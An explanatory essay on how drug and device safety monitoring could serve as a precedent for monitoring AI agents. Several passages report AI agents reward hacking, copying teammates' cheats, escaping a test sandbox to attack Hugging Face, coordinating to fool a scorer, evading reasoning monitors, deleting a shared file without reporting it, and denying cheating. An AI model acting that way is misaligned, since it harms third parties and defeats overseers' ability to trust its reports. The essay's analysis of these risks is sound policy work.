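# Drug and medical-device safety monitoring as a precedent for monitoring deployed AI agents

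## How drugs and devices are monitored after approval, and why AI agents invite the comparison

Pharmacovigilance means detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines, especially after they go on sale. For medical devices, this is usually called post-market surveillance. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) do this work because trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every harm a product can cause. Since about 2019, researchers and advisory bodies have proposed similar monitoring for artificial intelligence (AI). The latest candidates for such monitoring are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools to take actions such as running code, browsing or sending messages.

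### One side effect, from trial to warning

Suppose a company develops a migraine tablet that injures the liver of about one user in 5,000, but nobody knows this yet. According to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024), drug trials generally have no more than 3,000 participants, and they under-represent the old, the young and people with other illnesses. In a trial of 3,000, the chance of seeing no liver injury at all is about 55%, and a single case would be easy to dismiss as coincidence. The regulator weighs the tablet's benefits against the harms it knows of and approves it. The label, the approved document stating a product's uses, doses, warnings and known harms, doesn't mention the liver.

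Two years later a million people have taken the tablet and around 200 of them have an injured liver. One is a woman of 61 whose skin turned yellow six weeks after her first dose. Her doctor suspects the tablet and fills in a form with the dose, the dates, the batch number, her other medicines and the outcome. This is a spontaneous report, meaning an unsolicited report of a suspected harm from a patient, professional, user or company. (Many of the other 199 cases never lead to one.)

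Drug-safety staff distinguish adverse events from adverse reactions. An adverse event is any harmful event that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse reaction is one that the product is at least suspected of causing. The suspicion can be wrong. This patient, for example, also took paracetamol, which can damage the liver by itself. The FDA warns users of its public database that the reports are unverified, that many are duplicates or incomplete, and that the underlying disease or another drug may explain the event.

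Over the following months, eleven more forms arrive from doctors who don't know one another. When the regulator's staff screen the database, they notice that liver injuries now make up a larger share of this tablet's reports than of other drugs' reports. This is a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate but is not proof. The threshold is deliberately low. The FDA publishes a list of potential signals every quarter, and it stresses in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean that the drug has the risk.

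EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives some idea of how much sifting this takes. The European database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025. EMA's team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, some of which came from the scientific literature rather than from reports. The EU's drug-safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, of which EMA had validated 33 and national authorities 27. About one in 36 of EMA's reviews therefore reached the committee, though the ratio is rough because a review late in one year can get there in the next.

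The next step is to find out whether the tablet caused the harm. The woman's liver recovered after she stopped taking it, a test known as a "dechallenge", which suggests that the tablet was the cause. No doctor would give her the drug again to see what happens, but another patient restarted it on his own and fell ill a second time. A "rechallenge" like this is stronger evidence. Assessors grade each case on a scale from "certain" to "unassessable". They also consider evidence from outside the reports. In Britain, a team of doctors, pharmacists and scientists at the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, reads the reports alongside trial data and the medical literature.

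The regulator can then close the matter, ask for more data, change the label, suspend the product or withdraw it. The FDA can also require a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy", a set of extra safeguards for a drug with serious risks. The migraine tablet gets a warning and a recommendation to test the liver. In the EU, the warning goes into a summary for doctors and a leaflet for patients, where the injury would be listed as "rare", meaning it affects between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 users. The twelve forms aren't enough to calculate that frequency, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Calculating it requires a study of a population with a known denominator, which is the number of people exposed or uses made. Meanwhile, doctors who have read the warning begin to check livers and find more injuries, which leads to new reports in the same database.

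Medical devices go through much the same cycle, except that manufacturers must also report some failures that hurt nobody. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* sets out the US rules, which require a manufacturer to report deaths and serious injuries to which its device may have contributed, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. For example, if an infusion pump stops and nobody is hurt because a nurse happens to be in the room, the manufacturer must still report it. This requirement matters for software because near misses, failures that could have caused serious harm but did not, are common there.

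### Thalidomide and the systems that followed it

Much of this monitoring goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Chemie-Grünenthal released in the late 1950s and that also relieved morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* recounts that sellers advertised the drug as completely safe until it was banned in November 1961, and that doctors received sample packets to give to pregnant patients. That year an Australian doctor, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, which normally affected about 1.5% of babies, affected up to 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide. In Germany a Dr Lenz raised the same suspicion. Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues (2018) point out in *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* that McBride's letter had all the elements of a modern spontaneous report, but no authority was systematically collecting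 such letters. WHO (2017) estimates that 10,000 babies were born with deformities, while *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* gives 12,000. The United States escaped the worst because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had withheld approval.

Governments tightened the rules before approval and also began to collect reports after it. In 1963 the World Health Assembly called for "a systematic collection of information on serious adverse drug reactions", particularly after a medicine had reached the public, according to WHO's *Networks*. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964. In 1968 ten countries with national schemes formed the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring, which now has over 170 member countries and territories. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* explains that countries pool their reports because a pattern of harm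 that may not be evident in one country's data can appear in the combined data.

On 11 March 2026 the US FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is to replace seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year, according to the agency. The drug database, FAERS, moved immediately. The device database, MAUDE, was due to follow by the end of May, but in late July the FDA's *MDR Data Files* still described that move as upcoming. Older studies refer to FAERS and MAUDE, so both names will stay in use for years. AEMS publishes reports in real time, while the old systems published them quarterly. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* said at the launch that it was unclear how anyone would check the reports for credibility.

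EMA runs the European Union's system, EudraVigilance. It holds over 31 million reports on nearly 18 million cases, since one case can produce a first report and several follow-ups. The British Yellow Card scheme covers medicines, vaccines and devices and has taken reports from patients since 2005. Cave, the MHRA's chief safety officer, writes in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* that the scheme receives around 60,000 reports in an average year. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden keeps the worldwide collection, VigiBase, for the WHO programme. VigiBase held over 40 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024 (*VigiBase*, 2026). Adding these totals together would count many patients twice, because EMA has passed its reports on to VigiBase since 2017.

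### What a side effect of an agent might look like

Suppose the owner of a small plumbing firm asks an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent compares the firm's accounts with its bank statement, then writes and sends the reminders. It confuses two customers with the same surname and sends a final demand to the one who has paid. That customer takes it for a scam and ignores it, so after a week the agent passes her supposed debt to a collection agency. The owner doesn't notice the mistake. The customer never chose to use an agent and doesn't know one was involved. She finds out that something is wrong when a bank refuses her a loan.

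This harm to a third party resembles the liver injury in that it came from a product in ordinary use. It is less clear who would report it. The woman with the liver injury had a doctor, who sees many patients and knows what the tablet is, but the plumber's customer has nobody in that role. It is also less clear what "the product" is, because one company, the developer, made the model and another, the deployer, built it into an accounting service. The owner wrote the instruction, and his accounts may have been a mess. Human clerks make this kind of mistake too, so some cases would have happened anyway, and that background rate matters before anyone blames the agent. Unlike a tablet, though, the agent may well have left a log of every step it took.

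### How the comparison with AI came about

The comparison began in medicine. *Algorithmovigilance* (2019), a news item from the Regenstrief Institute, a US medical research institute, describes a policy forum where four of the institute's researchers discussed how to monitor algorithms in health care. Peter Embí, then the institute's president, brought the word into wider use with a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. In slides for a federal advisory committee, Embí (2024) defines algorithmovigilance as the methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. This is nearly the standard definition of pharmacovigilance, with "algorithms" replacing medicines. He wants such monitoring because, as the Regenstrief Institute quotes him, an algorithm performs differently with different data, settings and users. A tool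 that helps in one hospital may therefore do harm in another, even if its code has not changed.

Others soon asked for reporting on AI in general. In November 2023, the US National AI Advisory Committee recommended adverse event reporting to improve the monitoring of emerging AI risks, according to its document archive (NAIAC, 2025). A year later, Balendran and colleagues produced the fullest adaptation of the medical system, proposing a counterpart in medical AI for each of five existing practices.

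| Practice | With medicines | Proposal for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Safety studies in larger and more varied populations; periodic safety reports | Fresh tests on data from other periods, hospitals and clinical settings; studies of the effect on staff and patients |
| Case reporting | Patients, professionals and companies report the drug, the dose and the circumstances | Anyone in contact with the system reports its version, its hardware and software, and the sequence of events |
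| Data standards | A shared medical dictionary (MedDRA) and a shared message format | A shared vocabulary for data, models and measures of performance |
| Causality assessment | Stopping the drug or giving it again; grading how likely a causal link is | Reproducing the error; testing which component was responsible |
| Telling users | A summary for doctors and a leaflet for patients, with the known harms and how frequent they are | The same two documents for each AI system, plus a public database of known harms |

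The fourth row shows both the appeal of the analogy and its limits. If a model misreads a scan, an investigator can give the same scan to the same version and see it fail again, which is a cleaner rechallenge than is usually possible in medicine. Balendran and colleagues note that regulators mainly approve "locked" systems, which do not change in use, and this makes the test much easier to repeat. The invoice agent is harder to test. By the time anyone investigates, the inbox and the bank statement have changed, and even if they had not, the same agent might make different choices on a second run.

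Balendran and colleagues acknowledge several differences between drugs and AI. Many AI models reach the market with little standardised testing, their performance depends on workflows and other software as well as on patients, and developers can update them far more easily than a company can change a drug. Analysing AI errors may also require access to individual patients' records, whereas drug-safety studies can use data without names. Balendran and colleagues argue by analogy and report no trial of any of the five practices on an AI system. They suggest that the ideas apply outside health care but work them out only for hospitals and patients.

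Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, applied the idea further from medicine, to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other applications run. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so somebody has to learn what goes wrong in practice. They add that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that an adverse event system uncovers, perhaps without new powers specific to AI.

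*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including surfacing novel risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. One careful report may be enough to reveal a new kind of failure, as McBride's letter nearly was. But an insurer needs a rate, which requires a measure of total use as well as a count of incidents. Drug databases have never been able to supply that measure from reports alone.

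Most of this work concerns medical AI or models in general, and it predates the agent incidents of 2026. This matters because a model that reads scans gives its answer to a doctor, who can ignore it, whereas an agent may have sent a letter before anyone looks. It therefore seems unsafe to adopt or dismiss the medical system whole, and better to ask what each practice needs in order to work and whether those conditions hold for agents. The doctor's form was useful because she saw the injury, suspected the tablet and knew where to write, and because her patient's tablet was chemically the same as the one in the other eleven reports. The plumber's customer knows only that a bank has turned her down. By the time she traces the refusal to an agent, its developer may have replaced the model behind it.

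## What testing before release can and cannot show

A new drug normally passes through three phases of human trials. In phase I a few dozen people, mostly healthy volunteers, take it while researchers look for basic toxicity and a tolerable dose. Phase II tests it in perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease, for a first look at whether it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an older treatment in hundreds or a few thousand patients. The company then sends the regulator a dossier of the results, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls massive, and the regulator uses it to decide whether the drug can be sold.

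Researchers choose the size of a phase III trial mainly by how many patients they need to show a benefit, and they have to look for harms among those same patients. If half get a placebo, only 1,500 people in a trial of 3,000 take the drug. Organisers also tend to exclude pregnant women, people with liver damage and people taking several other medicines, partly to protect them and partly because a mixed group makes a benefit harder to see. Trials last a limited time, too. For long-term drugs for conditions that aren't life-threatening, the international guideline ICH E1 recommends about 1,500 people in all, with 300 to 600 taking the drug for six months and only 100 for a year. Such data can't show an injury that develops in the third year.

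### The rule of three

If nothing goes wrong in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a drug trial, suppose the drug injures each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that none of the n patients is injured is then (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

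With 3,000 patients on the drug and no liver injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate is one in 1,000, so the trial is compatible with as many as 1,000 injuries among the first million users. The migraine tablet's true rate, one in 5,000, is well below that bound. By the same rule, a company would need to test the tablet on about 15,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent runs it 1,000 times before release and finds no harmful runs. The upper bound on the rate of harmful runs is then 0.3%. If customers start a million runs a day, the test result would be consistent with up to about 3,000 harmful runs a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell from the test.

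Agent developers can test on a much larger scale than drug companies because runs are cheap and need no volunteers. Under the rule of three, a million runs without a failure would lower the bound to about three failures a day. But the rule assumes that the n cases are independent and come from the same population as later use. Drug trials meet the first assumption quite well and the second badly, while agent tests have trouble with both.

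### Why the agent figure is weaker

Runs of an agent are closer to copies of each other than patients in a drug trial are, since one patient's liver injury doesn't cause another's. If a tester builds 25 tasks and runs each one 40 times, the repeats mostly duplicate the first result. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 49 independent ones.

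Agents also affect each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. "Reward hacking" here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and when the shared record marked that cheat as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. Marking it as rejected helped little, and most agents still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. These were set tasks in artificial teams, so the percentages won't carry over to real workplaces. But the experiments show that a developer who tests agents one at a time can get a clean result and learn very little about how the same agents behave in a shared workspace.

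Something similar has happened outside a designed experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Counting these as 1,200 independent runs would therefore have been a serious mistake.

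Testers also can't draw tasks at random from future use, because nobody knows what that use will be. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the grading function. Some models hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions. The paper's suggested explanation is that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution stays within reach. If that is right, a test made up of tasks an agent can solve honestly will underestimate how often it cheats when customers give it tasks it can't. Simple hardening of the test environment also cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 88%, without lowering the success rate.

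Test conditions can also differ from real use on purpose. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how it tested an OpenAI model before release. Other language models simulated the entire scenario, so no action reached a real computer. The testers switched off the filters that normally block attacks to see what the model would attempt. It attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This result is worth knowing before release, but it doesn't estimate how often customers' agents will attack anyone, because customers get the filters and work with real systems.

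The last difficulty has no counterpart in pharmacology. A tablet acts on the liver the same way in a trial as at home, but a language model responds to text that may reveal that the task is a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for signs that a model has recognised a test, such as a remark in its written reasoning. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, the safety document for two new models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

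Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews such documents at length, expects later versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes its approach. He also considers the new model's roughly unchanged alignment scores a step backward, because he expects the tests to become more misleading. Both are forecasts, and more signs that the model recognises tests don't prove that it acts differently when it detects none. But even the possibility makes the calculation unreliable. If an agent took 900 of the 1,000 runs for tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 would be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

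| What is true of the 1,000 clean runs | Independent runs they are worth | 95% upper bound on failures | Possible failures in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent and typical of real use | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| The agent behaved well in 900 because it recognised a test | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 25 tasks repeated 40 times, correlation 0.5 | 49 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 25 tasks repeated 40 times, repeats identical | 25 | 11% | 110,000 |

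Even the lower rows are optimistic, because they still depend on the test tasks being typical, and no formula corrects for tasks that nobody thought to include.

### What the tests do measure

Tests are better at comparing models than at predicting harm. A recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

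| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

(Open-weight models are those whose parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone can copy, change and run them.)

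A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and a deployer choosing a model could reasonably act on it. Smaller differences are less certain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as one would get from 140 independent runs. By the rule of three, even a model that never cheated in 140 such runs could still have a true cheating rate of about 2%. It is also unclear how these rates relate to daily use, because a useful test scenario must contain a tempting shortcut and much office work doesn't. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

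Cheating can also distort capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and are usually run by developers before release. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have solved a hard task when it has only exploited the setup. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, notes that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. An investigator would therefore be unwise to rely on an agent's own account of what it did, before or after release.

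### Whether agents meet the conditions for approval

Drug trials miss harms too, yet regulators still approve drugs based on them. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, asked what makes this workable for drugs and whether the most advanced AI models share those features. They define "approval regulation" as a regime in which a company must test a product before selling it and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether to allow the sale. Their 2024 analysis covers AI models in general. Agents make some of the problems it raises harder to solve, and perhaps make one easier.

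Approval needs an identifiable product. In medicine this is the molecule, and the law defines which molecules count as new. An AI model's risks can change when someone trains it further or puts new software around it, and an agent is a model plus instructions, tools and permissions. One accounting service may let its agent draft payment reminders, while another, using the same model, lets its agent send them and call in a collection agency. It's hard to see what a single approval covering both would mean, and later updates make the product even harder to identify. Monitoring after release has the same problem. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients only because the product and the experience are comparable.

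It also needs identifiable firms. The developers of the leading models are well known, but deployers are numerous and make many of the decisions that affect safety. They usually know less about the model than its developer does and have less money for testing. With an open-weight model, the developer may not even know who the deployers are. A drug has a sponsor, the company that submits the dossier and takes responsibility for it. The plumber's agent has at least two companies behind it, and each could plausibly blame the other.

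Carpenter and Ezell see the need for measurable risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle. Toxicologists have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, so a reviewer knows what to look for, how to measure it and what it leads to. For advanced AI, some harms have no known probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. They compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. This argument seems strongest for catastrophes. Many everyday agent failures, such as deleted files or payments to the wrong person, are easy enough to define and count, and Gray Swan's benchmark does roughly that for cheating. So the risk may be measurable for common harms but not for the rare ones that worry regulators most.

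The regulator must also be able to see the testing. Every experimental drug under study in the United States must be registered with the FDA, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians all know about the trial. An AI developer can test a model internally, keep few records and share only some of them. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could miss information: it may never learn of a laboratory, may see only some of the tests, or may approve a model and never see the modified version. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra show that an outside body can get access before release, though access to one model doesn't provide a complete record.

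Enforcement depends on catching those who skip the process. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers make it difficult to sell an unapproved drug on any scale. For AI, a large training run uses so much computing power that it could expose the developer. That helps with new frontier models but much less with agents, because someone can build an agent on an existing open-weight model without such a run. Enforcement can also miss developers in countries with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug mostly sits on a shelf, whereas others can steal or misuse an unreleased model. Even testing a model can harm outsiders. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and Hugging Face, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had not consented to the risk.

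Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approving AI may not exist yet, but they don't conclude that approval is impossible. They note that American drug regulation also began without those conditions. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect and remove drugs already on the market. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. The 1906 system is therefore a precedent for monitoring AI agents without an approval stage, although Congress later found that system too weak.

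### What the power to refuse adds

Much of the later monitoring depends on the FDA's power to withhold approval. A company that must convince the FDA tests more than it would for its own purposes, and it follows the FDA's methods because results from other methods may not count. The trials supply the label's list of known harms, so a doctor who sees an unusual reaction can check whether it's already listed. Approval also puts on record a named product and a named company that later reports can be linked to.

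Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug companies earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill to get its next drug approved. This gives it a reason to cooperate over the previous one. AI developers also depend on a stream of new models and might respond to the same incentive, but only if someone could hold up their next release.

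The record on post-approval studies suggests that this leverage has limits. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further research. Moore and Furberg, whose 2014 study Carpenter and Ezell cite, followed the new drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 research commitments (31%) and submitted another eight studies for review. They had done neither for the remaining 51 (60%). Some studies legitimately take longer than five years, and the figures cover a single year's approvals. Still, if companies were this slow under a regulator as powerful as the FDA, a developer's promise to study its agent after release deserves some scepticism. A deadline with a penalty, such as an approval that lapses, would address the problem more directly than a promise alone.

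### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes the best-developed case for borrowing from drug approval. The institute, which studies AI policy, argues that a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, because that is when the company most needs its approval. The FDA can still order recalls and monitor the market afterwards, but the institute says the agency is then significantly less able to act and less successful. AI law now relies almost entirely on enforcement after release, with fines that large technology companies can treat as a running cost.

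The institute also argues that drug companies learned much of what they know about their own products because they had to produce evidence for the FDA, and that AI developers might do the same under a similar duty. The duty would also force developers to show benefits. A regulator can't decide whether the risk of a mistaken final demand is acceptable without knowing how much time and money the invoice agent saves.

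Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in 2023, telling a US Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems and let it withdraw the licence. AI Now takes no position on a new agency. It thinks the FDA's methods fit specific applications best and may be unworkable for general-purpose models, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. An evaluator could test an invoicing agent on invoicing, but many agents will attempt whatever task a user types, so they have no list of approved uses to test against.

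Critics object to requiring approval before release. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call AI licensing a recipe for technological stagnation. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that established companies would capture the agency and that politicians would use it against companies they dislike. Londoño considers the second danger greater for AI than for drugs because AI produces speech. AI Now partly agrees about capture. It says that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition and that funding reviews through company fees gives the industry leverage over its regulator.

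Yet Londoño prefers the FDA's process to what the United States has now. As of late 2026, the country has no statutory approval process for frontier models, only a voluntary evaluation that the White House created by executive order in June. The order's text disclaims any licensing. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models that month, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned some weeks later with new guardrails, after private negotiations. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

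Londoño, a critic, calls this licensing in disguise. The sequence of events supports much of that description, because the test was officially voluntary but the government had a way to stop companies in practice. For monitoring, the more serious defect is that the review produced no public file. A doctor can at least check a new case against a drug's label. According to Londoño, nobody outside the negotiations knows what made Fable too dangerous to sell in June or safe enough in July, so a deployer who sees one of its agents do something alarming can't look up whether the reviewers had already seen it.

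## Who must report harm, and how quickly

A deployer whose agent does something alarming usually has no legal duty to tell a regulator. In medicine, the law specifies who must report, what they must report and how many days they have. The EU and three US states have written similar rules for AI. Some of the AI deadlines are shorter than the medical ones, but the rules cover far fewer kinds of event. None of the agent incidents of 2026 has clearly met the US thresholds.

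### The medical duties

Most of the duties fall on companies. American doctors and patients may report a suspected drug reaction, but they don't have to.

| Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US drug maker, after approval | An adverse event that is both serious and unexpected | 15 days |
| US company running a drug trial | A serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | 15 days, or 7 if it is fatal or life-threatening |
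| US device maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| US hospital or nursing home | A death (to the FDA and the maker) or serious injury (to the maker) in which a device may have played a part | 10 working days |
| EU device maker | A serious incident | 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 15 otherwise |

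An event is serious if it kills someone, threatens their life, puts them in hospital, disables them or causes a birth defect, and other important medical events can also qualify. It is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it. The first liver injuries from the migraine tablet are both serious and unexpected, so the company has 15 days to report each one. Once the label lists liver injury, the company can include further cases in a periodic report, due every quarter for the first three years and then once a year. This rule keeps urgent attention on new problems. Agents have no label, so a similar rule for them would need some other way of deciding what is already known.

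Suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report. When a doctor or patient reports a serious, unexpected event, an American drug company must pass it on even if its own doctors are sure that something else was the cause. The report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an event. The woman with the injured liver also took paracetamol, so the company could reasonably think its tablet was not the cause. Many of the other eleven cases probably have another explanation too. But if companies could hold each case back until they were convinced, the regulator might never see the pattern. The rules also say that a report is not an admission that the product caused the harm, which makes the duty easier for companies to accept.

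Device makers must report many malfunctions that hurt nobody, like the infusion pump's. Once a type of malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again, so makers must report later malfunctions of the same type even when they harm nobody. EU law has a similar effect because its definition of a serious incident includes events that "might have led" to death or a serious decline in health.

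Reporting also starts before approval. Deaths and life-threatening reactions in a trial must be reported within seven days, a shorter deadline than any the drug's maker will face once the drug is on sale, because other volunteers may be about to take their next dose. Reporting during trials may be the most important of the medical rules for AI, because most of the well-documented agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

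### What the AI laws count as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions of an AI incident in use and found that they differ mainly on near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses in its working definition but notes that there was no consensus as of July 2025. The laws use narrower terms, such as "serious incident" and "critical safety incident".

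| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No | Planned for August 2026; high-risk duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
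| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | The same "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | No | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" (defined below) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception by a model | January 2026 |
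| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Essentially California's | 72 hours | As in California | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially California's | 72 hours | As in California | Start of 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the same reporting deadlines as the EU's device law: 2, 10 and 15 days. The European Commission's 2021 draft also included the device law's wording on incidents that might have led to harm, but the final text left it out. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines start when a provider knows of a possible serious incident and finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

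For now, though, Article 73 has little to apply to. When the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form, it expected the duty to begin in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

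Article 55, which was not postponed, requires developers of the largest models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice for these developers adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a form for these reports too and, as in medicine, does not treat filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

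SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
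- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

Only the last of these can be a near miss. A "catastrophic" risk in this law means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027. The FDA releases much more, since anyone can read its individual device reports.

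Probably none of these five rules would require a report about the plumber's invoice agent. The wrong final demand injured nobody and disrupted no infrastructure, and a failed loan application falls far short of a catastrophe. If a drug caused an equally modest harm, its maker would at least list it in a periodic report.

Even a clear trigger doesn't settle what counts as one incident. If the invoice agent makes the same mistake at 300 firms, the developer could reasonably file one report or 300. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. In medicine, each patient is normally a separate case, which makes it possible to count cases.

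### The attack on Hugging Face

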